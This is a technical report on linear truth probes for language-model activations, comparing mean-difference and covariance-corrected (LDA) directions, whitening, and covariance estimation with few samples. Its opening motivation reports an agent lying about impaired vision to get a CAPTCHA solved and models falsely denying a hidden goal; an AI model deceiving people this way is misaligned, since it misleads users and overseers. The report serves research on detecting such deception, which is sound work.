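# Covariance correction, linear discriminant analysis and whitening in truth probes

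## Truth probes, class means and covariance

A truth probe is a linear classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to score whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers run hundreds or thousands of labelled statements through the model, record the activations for each, and look for a direction along which true statements score high and false ones low. The simplest candidate is the direction from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, adjusts this direction to account for variation in the activations that is unrelated to truth. Researchers use both versions, sometimes in the same paper.

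People want truth probes because a model's output is weak evidence of what the model represents as true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's written reasoning revealed the lie, but Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, argue that overseers cannot rely on such reasoning, since training can make it less faithful and models are getting better at working without it. They also tested two models that deny having the same hidden goal, one honestly and one falsely, so the text alone cannot show which is lying. With the reasoning removed, a probe on the activations separated the two almost perfectly, though that probe was a small transformer and not a linear classifier. Even a perfect probe would recover only the model's view of the facts,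 which may be mistaken. Because Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, their probes cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### From statements to points

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list. The list for one token after one layer is an activation vector. Its length varies by model, from about 4,000 numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters to 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

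A statement produces many activation vectors, one per token and layer, so the researcher has to choose which to use. To make this choice, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, then swapped in vectors, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". After each swap they measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of vectors had a large effect: some at the city's name, some at the end of the statement, and some that already encoded the model's answer. The end-of-statement group seemed to store the model's judgement on the whole sentence, so they took their probe data from there, at the closing full stop in layer 15. Other choices work too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues averaged the vectors over all tokens of the model's response, at layer 33. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports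 that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers.

Once the token and layer are chosen, each statement in a dataset becomes a point. Marks and Tegmark's "cities" dataset uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement per city. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than one ending in any other country. The points form two clouds, one for the true class and one for the false class.

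A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold, and w is the harder of the two to choose. The score of a point x is wᵀx, the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the matching weight. The probe labels the statement true if the score exceeds the threshold. The threshold is often the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) instead describes subtracting the average activation from every point, then fitting a probe with a threshold of zero. If true and false statements are equally frequent, subtracting the average also puts the midpoint at zero.

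### Means, covariance and nuisance features

Write μ₁ for the mean activation of the true statements and μ₀ for that of the false ones. The mean-difference direction is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Papers also call it difference-in-means, difference of means or mass-mean. It depends only on the centres of the two clouds and ignores their shape.

The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes how activations spread around their class means. Computing it means subtracting from each activation the mean of its class, pooling the results across classes, and taking the variance of each coordinate (on the diagonal) and the covariance of each pair (off the diagonal). For Llama-3.3-70B, Σ is 8,192 × 8,192. It is useful here because the variance of a probe's score within a class is wᵀΣw for any weight vector w. The total covariance, which ignores the labels, equals Σ + ¼δδᵀ when the classes are equally frequent,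 because the gap δ between the two means adds variance.

In two dimensions, a cloud with covariance Σ looks like an ellipse. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis, so the axis length is proportional to the eigenvalue's square root. Suppose noise contributes a variance of 1 in every direction, and the topic of the statement adds a variance of 8 along the diagonal (1, 1). Then Σ has diagonal entries of 5 and off-diagonal entries of 4. Its eigenvalues are 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide.

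Real activations form an ellipsoid with thousands of axes of very unequal length, and nearly all the variation lies along a small number of long ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues report fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 in their data, though an appendix gives a looser figure of below 200.

Topic in this example is a nuisance feature, meaning a property other than truth that affects activations. Marks and Tegmark found another when they took activations from the last word of a statement instead of the full stop. The activations then sometimes clustered by that word along the directions of greatest variance, with true and false statements ending in "China" in the same cluster. How much such features matter depends on the data. In Marks and Tegmark's tightly templated datasets, where little besides truth varies, true and false statements separate along the two directions of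 greatest variance. In the more varied data of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the two classes mix along those directions and separate only along directions of lower variance.

A nuisance feature becomes a spurious feature when it is correlated with truth in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. One example is the probability a model assigns to a statement. Marks and Tegmark found that for LLaMA-2-70B, this probability correlated with truth at r = 0.85 on "cities". On the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that relied on probability would do very well on the plain statements but fail on the negated ones.

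A feature that varies equally among true and false statements increases the variance in the covariance matrix Σ along its direction without separating the class means. A spurious feature does separate them, so their difference δ points partly along that feature.

### Testing a probe

In-distribution testing uses statements from the same distribution as the training data. For example, Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. Out-of-distribution testing uses a different kind of statement, such as statements about Spanish translations for a probe trained only on statements about cities.

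Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe labels correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give the standard definition, which counts a tie as one half, so a probe that gives every statement the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. They note that accuracy is misleading when one class is rare, since a classifier can reach high accuracy by always predicting the common class.

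Accuracy and AUROC can also disagree on new data because only accuracy depends on the threshold. If a change of topic shifts all the activations the same way, the old threshold may be in the wrong place and accuracy may collapse. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the shift doesn't change.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe usually ranks false statements above true ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues built a dataset in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it had picked up a signal, but with the wrong sign.

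### Separation

Both measures follow from one number if the scores are well behaved. The separation of a probe with weights w is

D(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw).

The numerator is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Doubling w doubles both, so D depends only on the direction of w. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) calls this quantity d′, the discriminability index of signal detection theory, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) call it the signal-to-noise ratio in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

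Suppose true and false statements are equally frequent and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. Each class's scores are then also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ = √(wᵀΣw), and the two mean scores are Dσ apart. Let Φ(z) be the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

For accuracy, put the threshold at the midpoint. It lies D/2 standard deviations from either average. The probe gets a true statement wrong when its score falls more than D/2 standard deviations below the average for true statements, which happens with probability Φ(−D/2). By symmetry the error rate for false statements is the same, so

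accuracy = 1 − Φ(−D/2) = Φ(D/2).

For AUROC, draw one true and one false statement independently and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. The difference is Gaussian with mean Dσ. Its variance is 2σ², because the variances of independent quantities add. The true statement wins when the difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(Dσ / (√2 σ)) = Φ(D/√2).

| Separation D | Accuracy, Φ(D/2) | AUROC, Φ(D/√2) |
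| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.983 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 |

AUROC makes a probe look better than accuracy does. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a separation of about 2.3 and still mislabels roughly one statement in eight.

These formulas need weaker assumptions than the derivation suggests, because only the scores along w have to be Gaussian, not the whole distribution in 8,192 dimensions. A score that sums thousands of coordinates is often close to Gaussian. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte checked this across three models and several subject areas and found that most score distributions were close enough, with 73% having a skewness within 0.5 of zero. The worst departures came mostly from one dataset, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They also prove that the AUROC formula holds for classes with unequal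 covariances, provided that Σ is the average of the two. The accuracy formula, Φ(D/2), is only an approximation if one class spreads more widely along w than the other.

If the class means differ by δ = (4, 0) in the earlier example, where the ellipse has variances 9 and 1, a probe along δ with weights w = (1, 0) has a gap of 4 between the average scores and a within-class variance of 5. Its separation is 4/√5, about 1.8, and its accuracy is 81%. A probe along the short axis of the ellipse, with w = (1, −1), has the same gap but a within-class variance of only 2. Its separation is 4/√2, about 2.8, and its accuracy is 92%. The second probe does better because the variation due to topic cancels out of its score.

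Covariance correction makes this kind of adjustment systematically by replacing δ with Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark applied it only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used plain δ for every other test set. They reasoned that δ is the better guess at how the model represents truth, while the corrected direction gives a good decision boundary for the particular nuisance features in one dataset. Anyone who builds a truth probe has to choose between the two directions, usually before knowing what kinds of statements the probe will be used on.

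## What the inverse covariance does, and when it raises accuracy

The choice between δ and Σ⁻¹δ entered research on truth probes through two formulas in Marks and Tegmark. They subtract the overall mean from every activation and then define a plain probe and a corrected one:

p_mm(x) = logistic(δᵀx)

p_mm^iid(x) = logistic(δᵀΣ⁻¹x)

"mm" stands for mass-mean, and the superscript "iid" (independent and identically distributed) marks the probe reserved for test data drawn like the training data. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns any score t into a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the scores, so the two probes differ only in their direction. Probe names in later papers can be misleading. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a "mean-difference" probe and credits it to Marks and Tegmark, but the pseudocode pools the covariances of the two classes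 and returns the inverse, so it is the corrected probe.

Marks and Tegmark motivate the correction with an example in which a model represents truth along one direction and another feature, such as topic, along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. They expect this to be common because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions and so cannot make all the feature directions perpendicular. If topic varies independently of truth, it does not separate the class means, and δ points exactly along the truth direction.

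The topic direction has a component along δ, so a probe along δ scores some statements higher just because of their topic. Tilting the probe away from the topic direction reduces this interference but loses a little of the truth signal. The direction that best detects truth therefore differs from the direction along which the model encodes it, and multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ determines how far to tilt the probe.

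### Two derivations

Bayes' rule gives the corrected direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point x is

log [p(x | true) / p(x | false)] = −½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

When we multiply this out, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is linear in x:

δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m), where m = ½(μ₁ + μ₀).

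Adding the log prior odds to δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) gives the log odds that the statement is true. When the classes are equally frequent, the prior term is zero, so the best rule is to answer "true" when δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) is positive. This rule is a linear probe with weights Σ⁻¹δ and a threshold at the midpoint m. Unequal frequencies move the threshold but do not change the probe's direction.

This also explains the logistic function in the corrected formula. With centred data and equally frequent classes, m is zero, and p_mm^iid(x) is exactly the probability that the statement is true. The plain probe's output is that probability only if Σ⁻¹δ = δ, for example when Σ is the identity matrix. Otherwise its labels and ranking are usable, but an output of 0.9 does not mean that the statement has a 90% probability of being true.

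No classifier of any kind, linear or not, is more accurate than Bayes' rule on these data. The same goes for AUROC: Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that the corrected score rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, so no other score can have a higher area under the curve. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the exact error rate as Φ(−Δ/2), where

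Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, and it is also the separation D of the corrected probe.

Fisher's 1936 argument does without the Gaussian assumption. His criterion amounts to maximizing the separation D(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality solves the problem in one line. Write the gap as wᵀδ = (Σ^½w)ᵀ(Σ^−½δ), the inner product of two vectors. It cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

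wᵀδ ≤ √(wᵀΣw) · √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and therefore D(w) ≤ Δ.

Equality holds only when the two vectors point the same way, that is, when w is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, restate the problem as minimizing the variance wᵀΣw while holding the gap wᵀδ fixed. Fisher's argument needs only means and covariances, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that this w gives the best separation among linear probes, which yields the best accuracy only if the scores are well behaved.

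Both arguments use the within-class covariance. In the population the total covariance, which mixes in the gap between the classes, leads to the same direction. For equally frequent classes, multiplying the corrected direction by the total covariance gives

(Σ + ¼δδᵀ)Σ⁻¹δ = (1 + ¼Δ²)δ,

a multiple of δ. Inverting the total covariance and applying it to δ must then return a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. So a researcher needs labels to find δ but not to find the matrix. Sadeghi and Becker use the general form of this equation to separate the two jobs of a direction. Σ⁻¹δ is a filter for reading activations, while δ is the pattern by which the classes differ, and multiplying the filter by the covariance recovers the pattern.

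### Whitening, one axis at a time

An appendix in Marks and Tegmark gives a more visual account. Multiply every activation by Σ^−½, the matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ and with each eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/√λ. After this whitening, both class clouds have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. No direction is noisier than any other, so the plain mean difference is now the best direction available. In the new coordinates it equals Σ^−½δ, and its score for a whitened activation is

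(Σ^−½δ)ᵀ(Σ^−½x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x.

Covariance correction is therefore equivalent to whitening the activations and then taking the difference between the class means. The difference has to be taken after whitening, because combining whitened activations with the δ from the original coordinates gives the weights Σ^−½δ instead of the fully corrected Σ^−1δ.

The eigenvectors of Σ show what happens to each part of δ. Call them u₁, u₂ and so on, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and write δ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …. Then

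Σ⁻¹δ = (a₁/λ₁)u₁ + (a₂/λ₂)u₂ + …

Δ² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

The correction divides each component of δ by the variance along its axis. Each axis adds a term to the squared separation, so an axis on which the class means differ only slightly can contribute most of the total if the activations hardly vary along it. In the varied datasets of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the two classes separate only along lower-variance directions. The terms from these directions are also the most prone to error when Σ is estimated from a limited number of statements.

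### A worked example

Marks and Tegmark's picture becomes a calculation once it has numbers. Let the class means be (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so that δ = (2, 0). Let a nuisance feature, independent of truth, move the activations along (0.6, 0.8) with variance 4, and add noise with variance 0.25 in each coordinate. The within-class covariance is

Σ = [[1.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]].

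The plain probe uses only the first coordinate. The gap between the class means on that coordinate is 2 and the standard deviation is √1.69 = 1.3, so the separation is 2/1.3 = 1.54 and the accuracy is Φ(0.77) = 77.9%. The nuisance feature accounts for 1.44 of the 1.69 variance, so it causes most of the plain probe's errors.

Inverting Σ gives a corrected direction proportional to (2.81, −1.92), about 34 degrees away from δ. The corrected probe has a separation of 3.25 and an accuracy of 94.8%. Scaled to length 1, it has a smaller gap than the plain probe, 1.65 instead of 2, but its standard deviation drops from 1.3 to 0.51. The nuisance feature now accounts for about 3% of the variance of the score. The axes of Σ show where the improvement comes from:

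| Axis of Σ | Variance λ | Component of δ (a) | Component of Σ⁻¹δ (a/λ) | Squared separation (a²/λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8), along the nuisance | 4.25 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to it | 0.25 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 10.24 |

The two components of δ are similar in size, but dividing each by its variance puts nearly all the weight on the quiet axis. A probe exactly perpendicular to the nuisance would score 94.5%, slightly less than the corrected probe, because it ignores the noisy axis, which still carries a little information about truth. Σ⁻¹δ keeps a small weight on that axis. The half-correction Σ^−½δ reaches 92.7%.

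The second coordinate has the same average for true and false statements, so it is useless on its own for telling them apart. The corrected probe still gives it a weight more than two-thirds as large as the first coordinate's, because it measures the nuisance well and subtracting it reduces the nuisance in the first coordinate. Fan and colleagues show that if only one of two features differs between the classes, adding the other multiplies the squared separation by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between them within a class. Here ρ is 0.88 and the factor is 4.47, so the separation grows by a factor of √4.47, or about 2.11.

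Simplifying a probe by keeping only the coordinates whose means differ most would discard the second coordinate and lose the whole gain.

This holds when the test statements have the same covariance as the training statements. If the nuisance feature behaves differently in the test data, the same tilt may lower accuracy.

### When there is a gain, and how large it can be

With Σ known exactly and test data from the same distribution, the correction never lowers the separation, since Σ⁻¹δ maximizes it. The useful question is when it raises it. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of δ's squared length that lie along each axis, so that they add up to 1. The squared ratio of the corrected separation to the plain one is

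(δᵀΣδ)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) / (δᵀδ)² = (p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + …)(p₁/λ₁ + p₂/λ₂ + …).

The first factor is the average variance over the axes, weighted by how much of δ lies on each, and the second is the average of the reciprocal variances with the same weights. Their product is 1 if the variance is the same on every axis where δ has a nonzero component, and more than 1 otherwise. There is therefore no gain if and only if those variances are equal, which means that δ is an eigenvector of Σ, a result that Fan and colleagues also obtain from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

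The plain probe remains optimal even for an extremely elongated cloud, provided that δ lies along one of the cloud's axes. Work on language models tends to mention a more restrictive case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) correctly notes that the plain and covariance-corrected directions coincide when the class covariances are equal and spherical. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) states that they coincide only when Σ is proportional to the identity, which is too strict.

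Rotating the nuisance feature in the worked example, with every variance and the length of δ unchanged, makes this concrete:

| Angle between nuisance and δ | Accuracy, plain δ | Accuracy, Σ⁻¹δ | Ratio of separations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 68.6% | 68.6% | 1.00 |
| 30° | 71.0% | 86.1% | 1.96 |
| 45° | 74.8% | 92.7% | 2.18 |
| 53° (the worked example) | 77.9% | 94.8% | 2.11 |
| 60° | 81.4% | 96.0% | 1.96 |
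| 90° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 1.00 |

A nuisance feature at right angles to δ does not lower accuracy, so there is nothing to correct. One parallel to δ lowers accuracy the most, but no linear probe can remove it without also removing the truth signal. The correction raises accuracy at the angles in between, with the largest gain at 45 degrees.

The Kantorovich inequality puts a ceiling on the gain. Let M and s be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ, and κ = M/s their ratio. For any eigenvalue λ between them, (M − λ)(λ − s) is at least zero, which rearranges to

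1/λ ≤ (M + s − λ)/(Ms).

Average both sides with the weights p and call the average variance A. The squared ratio of separations is then at most A(M + s − A)/(Ms). This is largest when A is halfway between M and s, where it equals (M + s)²/(4Ms). Taking the square root,

ratio of separations ≤ (1 + κ)/(2√κ).

In the worked example, κ = 4.25/0.25 = 17 and the bound is 2.18, so the gain of 2.11 is close to the largest possible. The gain reaches the bound only when δ is split equally between the longest and shortest axes, as in the 45-degree row.

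For large κ the bound is roughly √κ/2. If the longest axis had 10,000 times the variance of the shortest, the bound would allow a fiftyfold gain. Activations have axes of very unequal length, so the bound rules out little for real probes. The actual gain depends on how δ is spread over the axes.

The effect of a given ratio on accuracy is easy to overstate. Fan and colleagues consider a covariance with κ = 10 in which half the eigenvalues are large, half are small, and δ loads equally on all of them. They correctly find that the correction multiplies the squared separation by about 3. In their illustration, however, they multiply the separation itself by 3 and report that the error falls from 30.9% to 6.7%. The separation should be multiplied by the square root of 3.025, or about 1.74, which reduces the error to about 19%.

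On real activations, δ is usually far from an eigenvector. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for sentiment on Yelp reviews. They had fewer examples than dimensions and could not invert their estimate of Σ, so they used (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) analyses the same family, which runs from linear discriminant analysis as c approaches zero to the plain mean difference as c grows without limit.

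On held-out examples from the same datasets, the best members of the family had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for plain δ. When c equaled the average variance per dimension, which was close to the best setting, the angle between the corrected direction and δ was roughly 63 to 76 degrees (cosine 0.25 to 0.46), about twice the tilt in the worked example.

Lee and colleagues found a smaller gain across more conditions. They trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated responses in three models and three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.834 for δ and 0.920 for a version of linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage. If the scores were Gaussian, those values would correspond to separations of about 1.4 and 2.0. Both studies had to estimate Σ, so their results combine the benefit of the correction with the harm from estimation error, and the benefit was evidently larger.

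The scores in Lee and colleagues' data are not exactly Gaussian, so the two separations are approximate. Normality tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for both classes in all nine conditions, but with thousands of examples such tests detect even small departures, and the absolute skewness never exceeded 0.55.

### When the two classes have different covariances

If true statements have covariance Σ₁ and false ones have a different covariance Σ₀, the quadratic terms in the Bayes derivation no longer cancel. The log odds keep a term −½xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x, so the best boundary between the classes is a curved surface that a linear probe can only approximate.

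Among linear probes, the direction Σ⁻¹δ still maximizes AUROC if the classes are Gaussian and Σ is the plain average of Σ₁ and Σ₀. Under these conditions the AUROC is still Φ(D/√2), and Σ⁻¹δ maximizes D. The usual pooled estimate, which Sadeghi and Becker also use, weights each class by its number of examples. In unbalanced datasets, this makes Σ closer to the larger class's covariance, so the resulting direction may be slightly suboptimal.

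Accuracy has no such guarantee, and the correction can lower it even with both covariances known exactly. Take δ = (2, 0) again, with

Σ₁ = [[0.04, 0], [0, 1]] for true statements and Σ₀ = [[4, 1.5], [1.5, 1]] for false ones.

Their average is [[2.02, 0.75], [0.75, 1]], and the corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.75). It raises the separation from 1.41 to 1.66 and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. Yet with the threshold at the midpoint, accuracy falls from 84.6% to 82.3%. The true statements vary so little along δ that the plain probe almost never mislabels one. Correcting the direction reduces the spread of the false statements but increases that of the true ones, and it adds more errors among true statements than it removes among false ones. Moving the threshold does not make the corrected probe more accurate than the plain one here, because the plain probe gains more from the move.

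I chose these numbers to be extreme.

Along δ, the false statements have a hundred times the variance of the true ones. Lee and colleagues' data show little sign of a difference that would make a curved boundary more accurate than a linear one. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, came within 0.002 AUROC of a regularized linear probe in all nine conditions.

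## Estimating the covariance with too few statements

In practice, researchers don't know Σ, so they estimate it from n labelled statements. The estimate is the sample covariance S, which here means the pooled within-class covariance with a divisor of n − 2. In d = 4,096 dimensions, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Truth datasets are small by comparison. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al.) uses about 1,200 statements for most of its types of truth, in 8,192 dimensions.

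A sample of 1,200 statements is plenty for measuring the variance along one direction chosen in advance. For Gaussian data, the relative standard error is √(2/n), or 4% for n = 1,200. But covariance correction divides by variances, so it depends most on the directions in which S has the least variance, and those directions are estimated from the same sample.

### Why inversion amplifies noise

Once each class is centred on its mean, the n activations span at most n − 2 dimensions. If n − 2 is less than d, the training statements have no within-class variation along some directions. S then has eigenvalues of zero, so S⁻¹ does not exist.

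With more statements, S is invertible, but its smallest eigenvalues are too small. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the lowest sample variance in any direction, and among thousands of dimensions there is always some direction in which the sample varies much less than the population. The largest eigenvalue is too large for the same reason. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows that the eigenvalues of S are more spread out around their average than the true ones, and that the excess spread equals the expected squared error of S.

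The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the size of the effect when n and d are both large. If Σ is the identity matrix, so that every true eigenvalue is 1, the eigenvalues of S fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/n. For d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, that is from 0.009 to 3.63. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the part of the mean difference along the eigenvector of S with the smallest eigenvalue by 1/0.009, or about 111, when the right factor is 1. New statements have variance 1 along that eigenvector, not 0.009, so the large weight mostly adds noise to their scores.

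### How accuracy depends on the number of statements

The accuracy lost by estimating Σ is easy to calculate when Σ is the identity. If the class means are 4 apart and the classes are equally large, an ideal probe has an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7%.

The estimate δ̂ of the plain mean difference has an error variance of 4/n in each coordinate, which adds 4d/n = 4γ to its squared length. The product δᵀδ̂ stays close to 16, so the separation is 16/√(16 + 4γ). For n = 5,000, the separation is 3.64 and the accuracy is 96.6%.

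LDA uses S⁻¹δ̂ instead. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the average of the reciprocal eigenvalues of S is 1/(1 − γ), and the average of their squares is 1/(1 − γ)³. Because the axes of S point in random directions here, the gap between the class scores grows by 1/(1 − γ) and the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of 1/(1 − γ)³. This multiplies the separation by √(1 − γ) = 0.43, reducing it to 1.55. Accuracy falls by more than 18 percentage points, to 78.1%, because LDA estimates a correction that this example does not need.

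When S has no inverse, some software uses the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. It replaces each nonzero eigenvalue with its reciprocal and leaves the zeros at zero, so it discards the part of δ̂ outside the span of the centred training data. Adding a tiny multiple of the identity to S before inverting keeps that part and gives it a very large weight. Compared with the plain mean difference, the pseudoinverse multiplies the separation by √((n/d)(1 − n/d)), while adding the tiny multiple of the identity multiplies it by √(1 − n/d). Once n exceeds d, both methods are the same as ordinary LDA.

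| Statements n | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S | Mean difference | LDA, pseudoinverse | LDA, tiny multiple of identity added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 92.0% | 72.7% | 88.9% |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 94.9% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.0001 | 96.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 96.6% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 8,192 | 0.09 | 97.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 40,960 | 0.47 | 97.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

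Both versions of LDA fall to chance when n is close to d. Adding statements helps the pseudoinverse version at first because the pseudoinverse discards less of δ̂, and accuracy reaches about 80% near n = 2,300. But adding statements also moves the smallest nonzero eigenvalue closer to zero, and its reciprocal soon dominates the probe. Past n = d, more statements bring the small eigenvalues back up towards 1. Without regularization, LDA can therefore produce a much worse probe from 4,000 statements than from 1,000.

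### The general formula

The identity case is an instance of a formula that Deev (1970) and Raudys (1972) derived for plug-in LDA, which means LDA with sample estimates in place of the true means and covariance. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* recovers it, together with a formula for the mean difference. In this report's notation they are

accuracy of LDA ≈ Φ( ½ Δ² √(1 − γ) / √(Δ² + 4γ) )

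accuracy of the mean difference ≈ Φ( ½ |δ|² / √(|δ|²m₁ + 4γm₂) ),

where Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, |δ| is the ordinary distance, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the true eigenvalues and of their squares.

The formulas assume Gaussian classes of equal size with a shared covariance. They hold in the limit as n and d grow together, with the eigenvalues of Σ staying between fixed positive bounds. They also assume that the coordinates of δ are independent random draws, so the truth signal is not concentrated along any particular axis of Σ. The LDA formula also requires γ < 1. Truth activations violate several of these conditions, so the formulas are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a real probe's accuracy.

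Σ enters the LDA formula only through Δ. LDA gives the same labels after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it loses no accuracy when the data are stretched. The paper proves that, for a given |δ| and an average eigenvalue of 1, the identity is the worst possible covariance for LDA. The mean difference does worst when the eigenvalues are as spread out as the bounds allow.

The ranking can therefore reverse with the same number of statements. If d and n stay at 4,096 and 5,000, but half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.9, half are 0.1, and the class means are 2 apart, the ideal accuracy is 98.9%. LDA reaches 81.8% and the mean difference 73.7%. LDA still loses more than half of the available separation to estimation error, but it gains more from the covariance correction than it loses to this error.

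### Bickel and Levina's worst case

Bickel and Levina's *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (2004) is the best-known warning against LDA in high dimensions. It compares Fisher's rule, with a pseudoinverse where necessary, to the independence rule, also called naive Bayes. The independence rule sets every off-diagonal entry of S to zero, so it divides each coordinate of δ̂ by that coordinate's variance.

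Their theorem concerns the worst case over a set of problems: Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, eigenvalues between two fixed positive bounds, and a Mahalanobis distance of at least some minimum Δ. If d/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule tends to one half, which is chance. If log d becomes negligible compared with n, the worst-case accuracy of the independence rule tends to

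Φ( Δ√K / (1 + K) ),

where K is the largest ratio of the top to the bottom eigenvalue that any correlation matrix in the set can have. With K = 1 this is Φ(Δ/2), the ideal accuracy.

The proof that Fisher's rule fails uses Σ = I. In that case the sample axes point in random directions, and the pseudoinverse keeps only about n/d of the squared length of the mean difference. The theorem therefore shows that LDA can fail badly when there are no correlations to correct for, but not that it fails on strongly correlated data. Truth probes are also some way from the theorem's limit of infinite d/n, since 8,192 dimensions and 1,200 statements give a ratio of about 7.

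The favorable result for the independence rule depends on two restrictions. One is that the class means lie in a set where later coordinates matter less and less, in a known order, so they can be estimated accurately even when d is much larger than n. Without this restriction, errors in the estimated means alone can reduce a probe to chance accuracy. In the identity example, the plain mean difference has separation 16/√(16 + 4γ), which tends to zero as γ grows.

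The other restriction is the bound on K. Bickel and Levina give an example in which every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, so K grows with the number of dimensions and the independence rule also falls to chance in the worst case. They estimated K at about 30 for a leukaemia dataset, using the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample correlation matrix, and the independence rule did much better than Fisher's on that dataset. With K = 30, the formula guarantees only 35% of the ideal separation, so the rule probably did much better than its worst case. Language-model activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along thousands of others, so K is likely to be far larger and the guaranteed separation close to zero.

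### Shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces S by a mixture of S and a multiple of the identity:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)S + λ(tr S/d)I.

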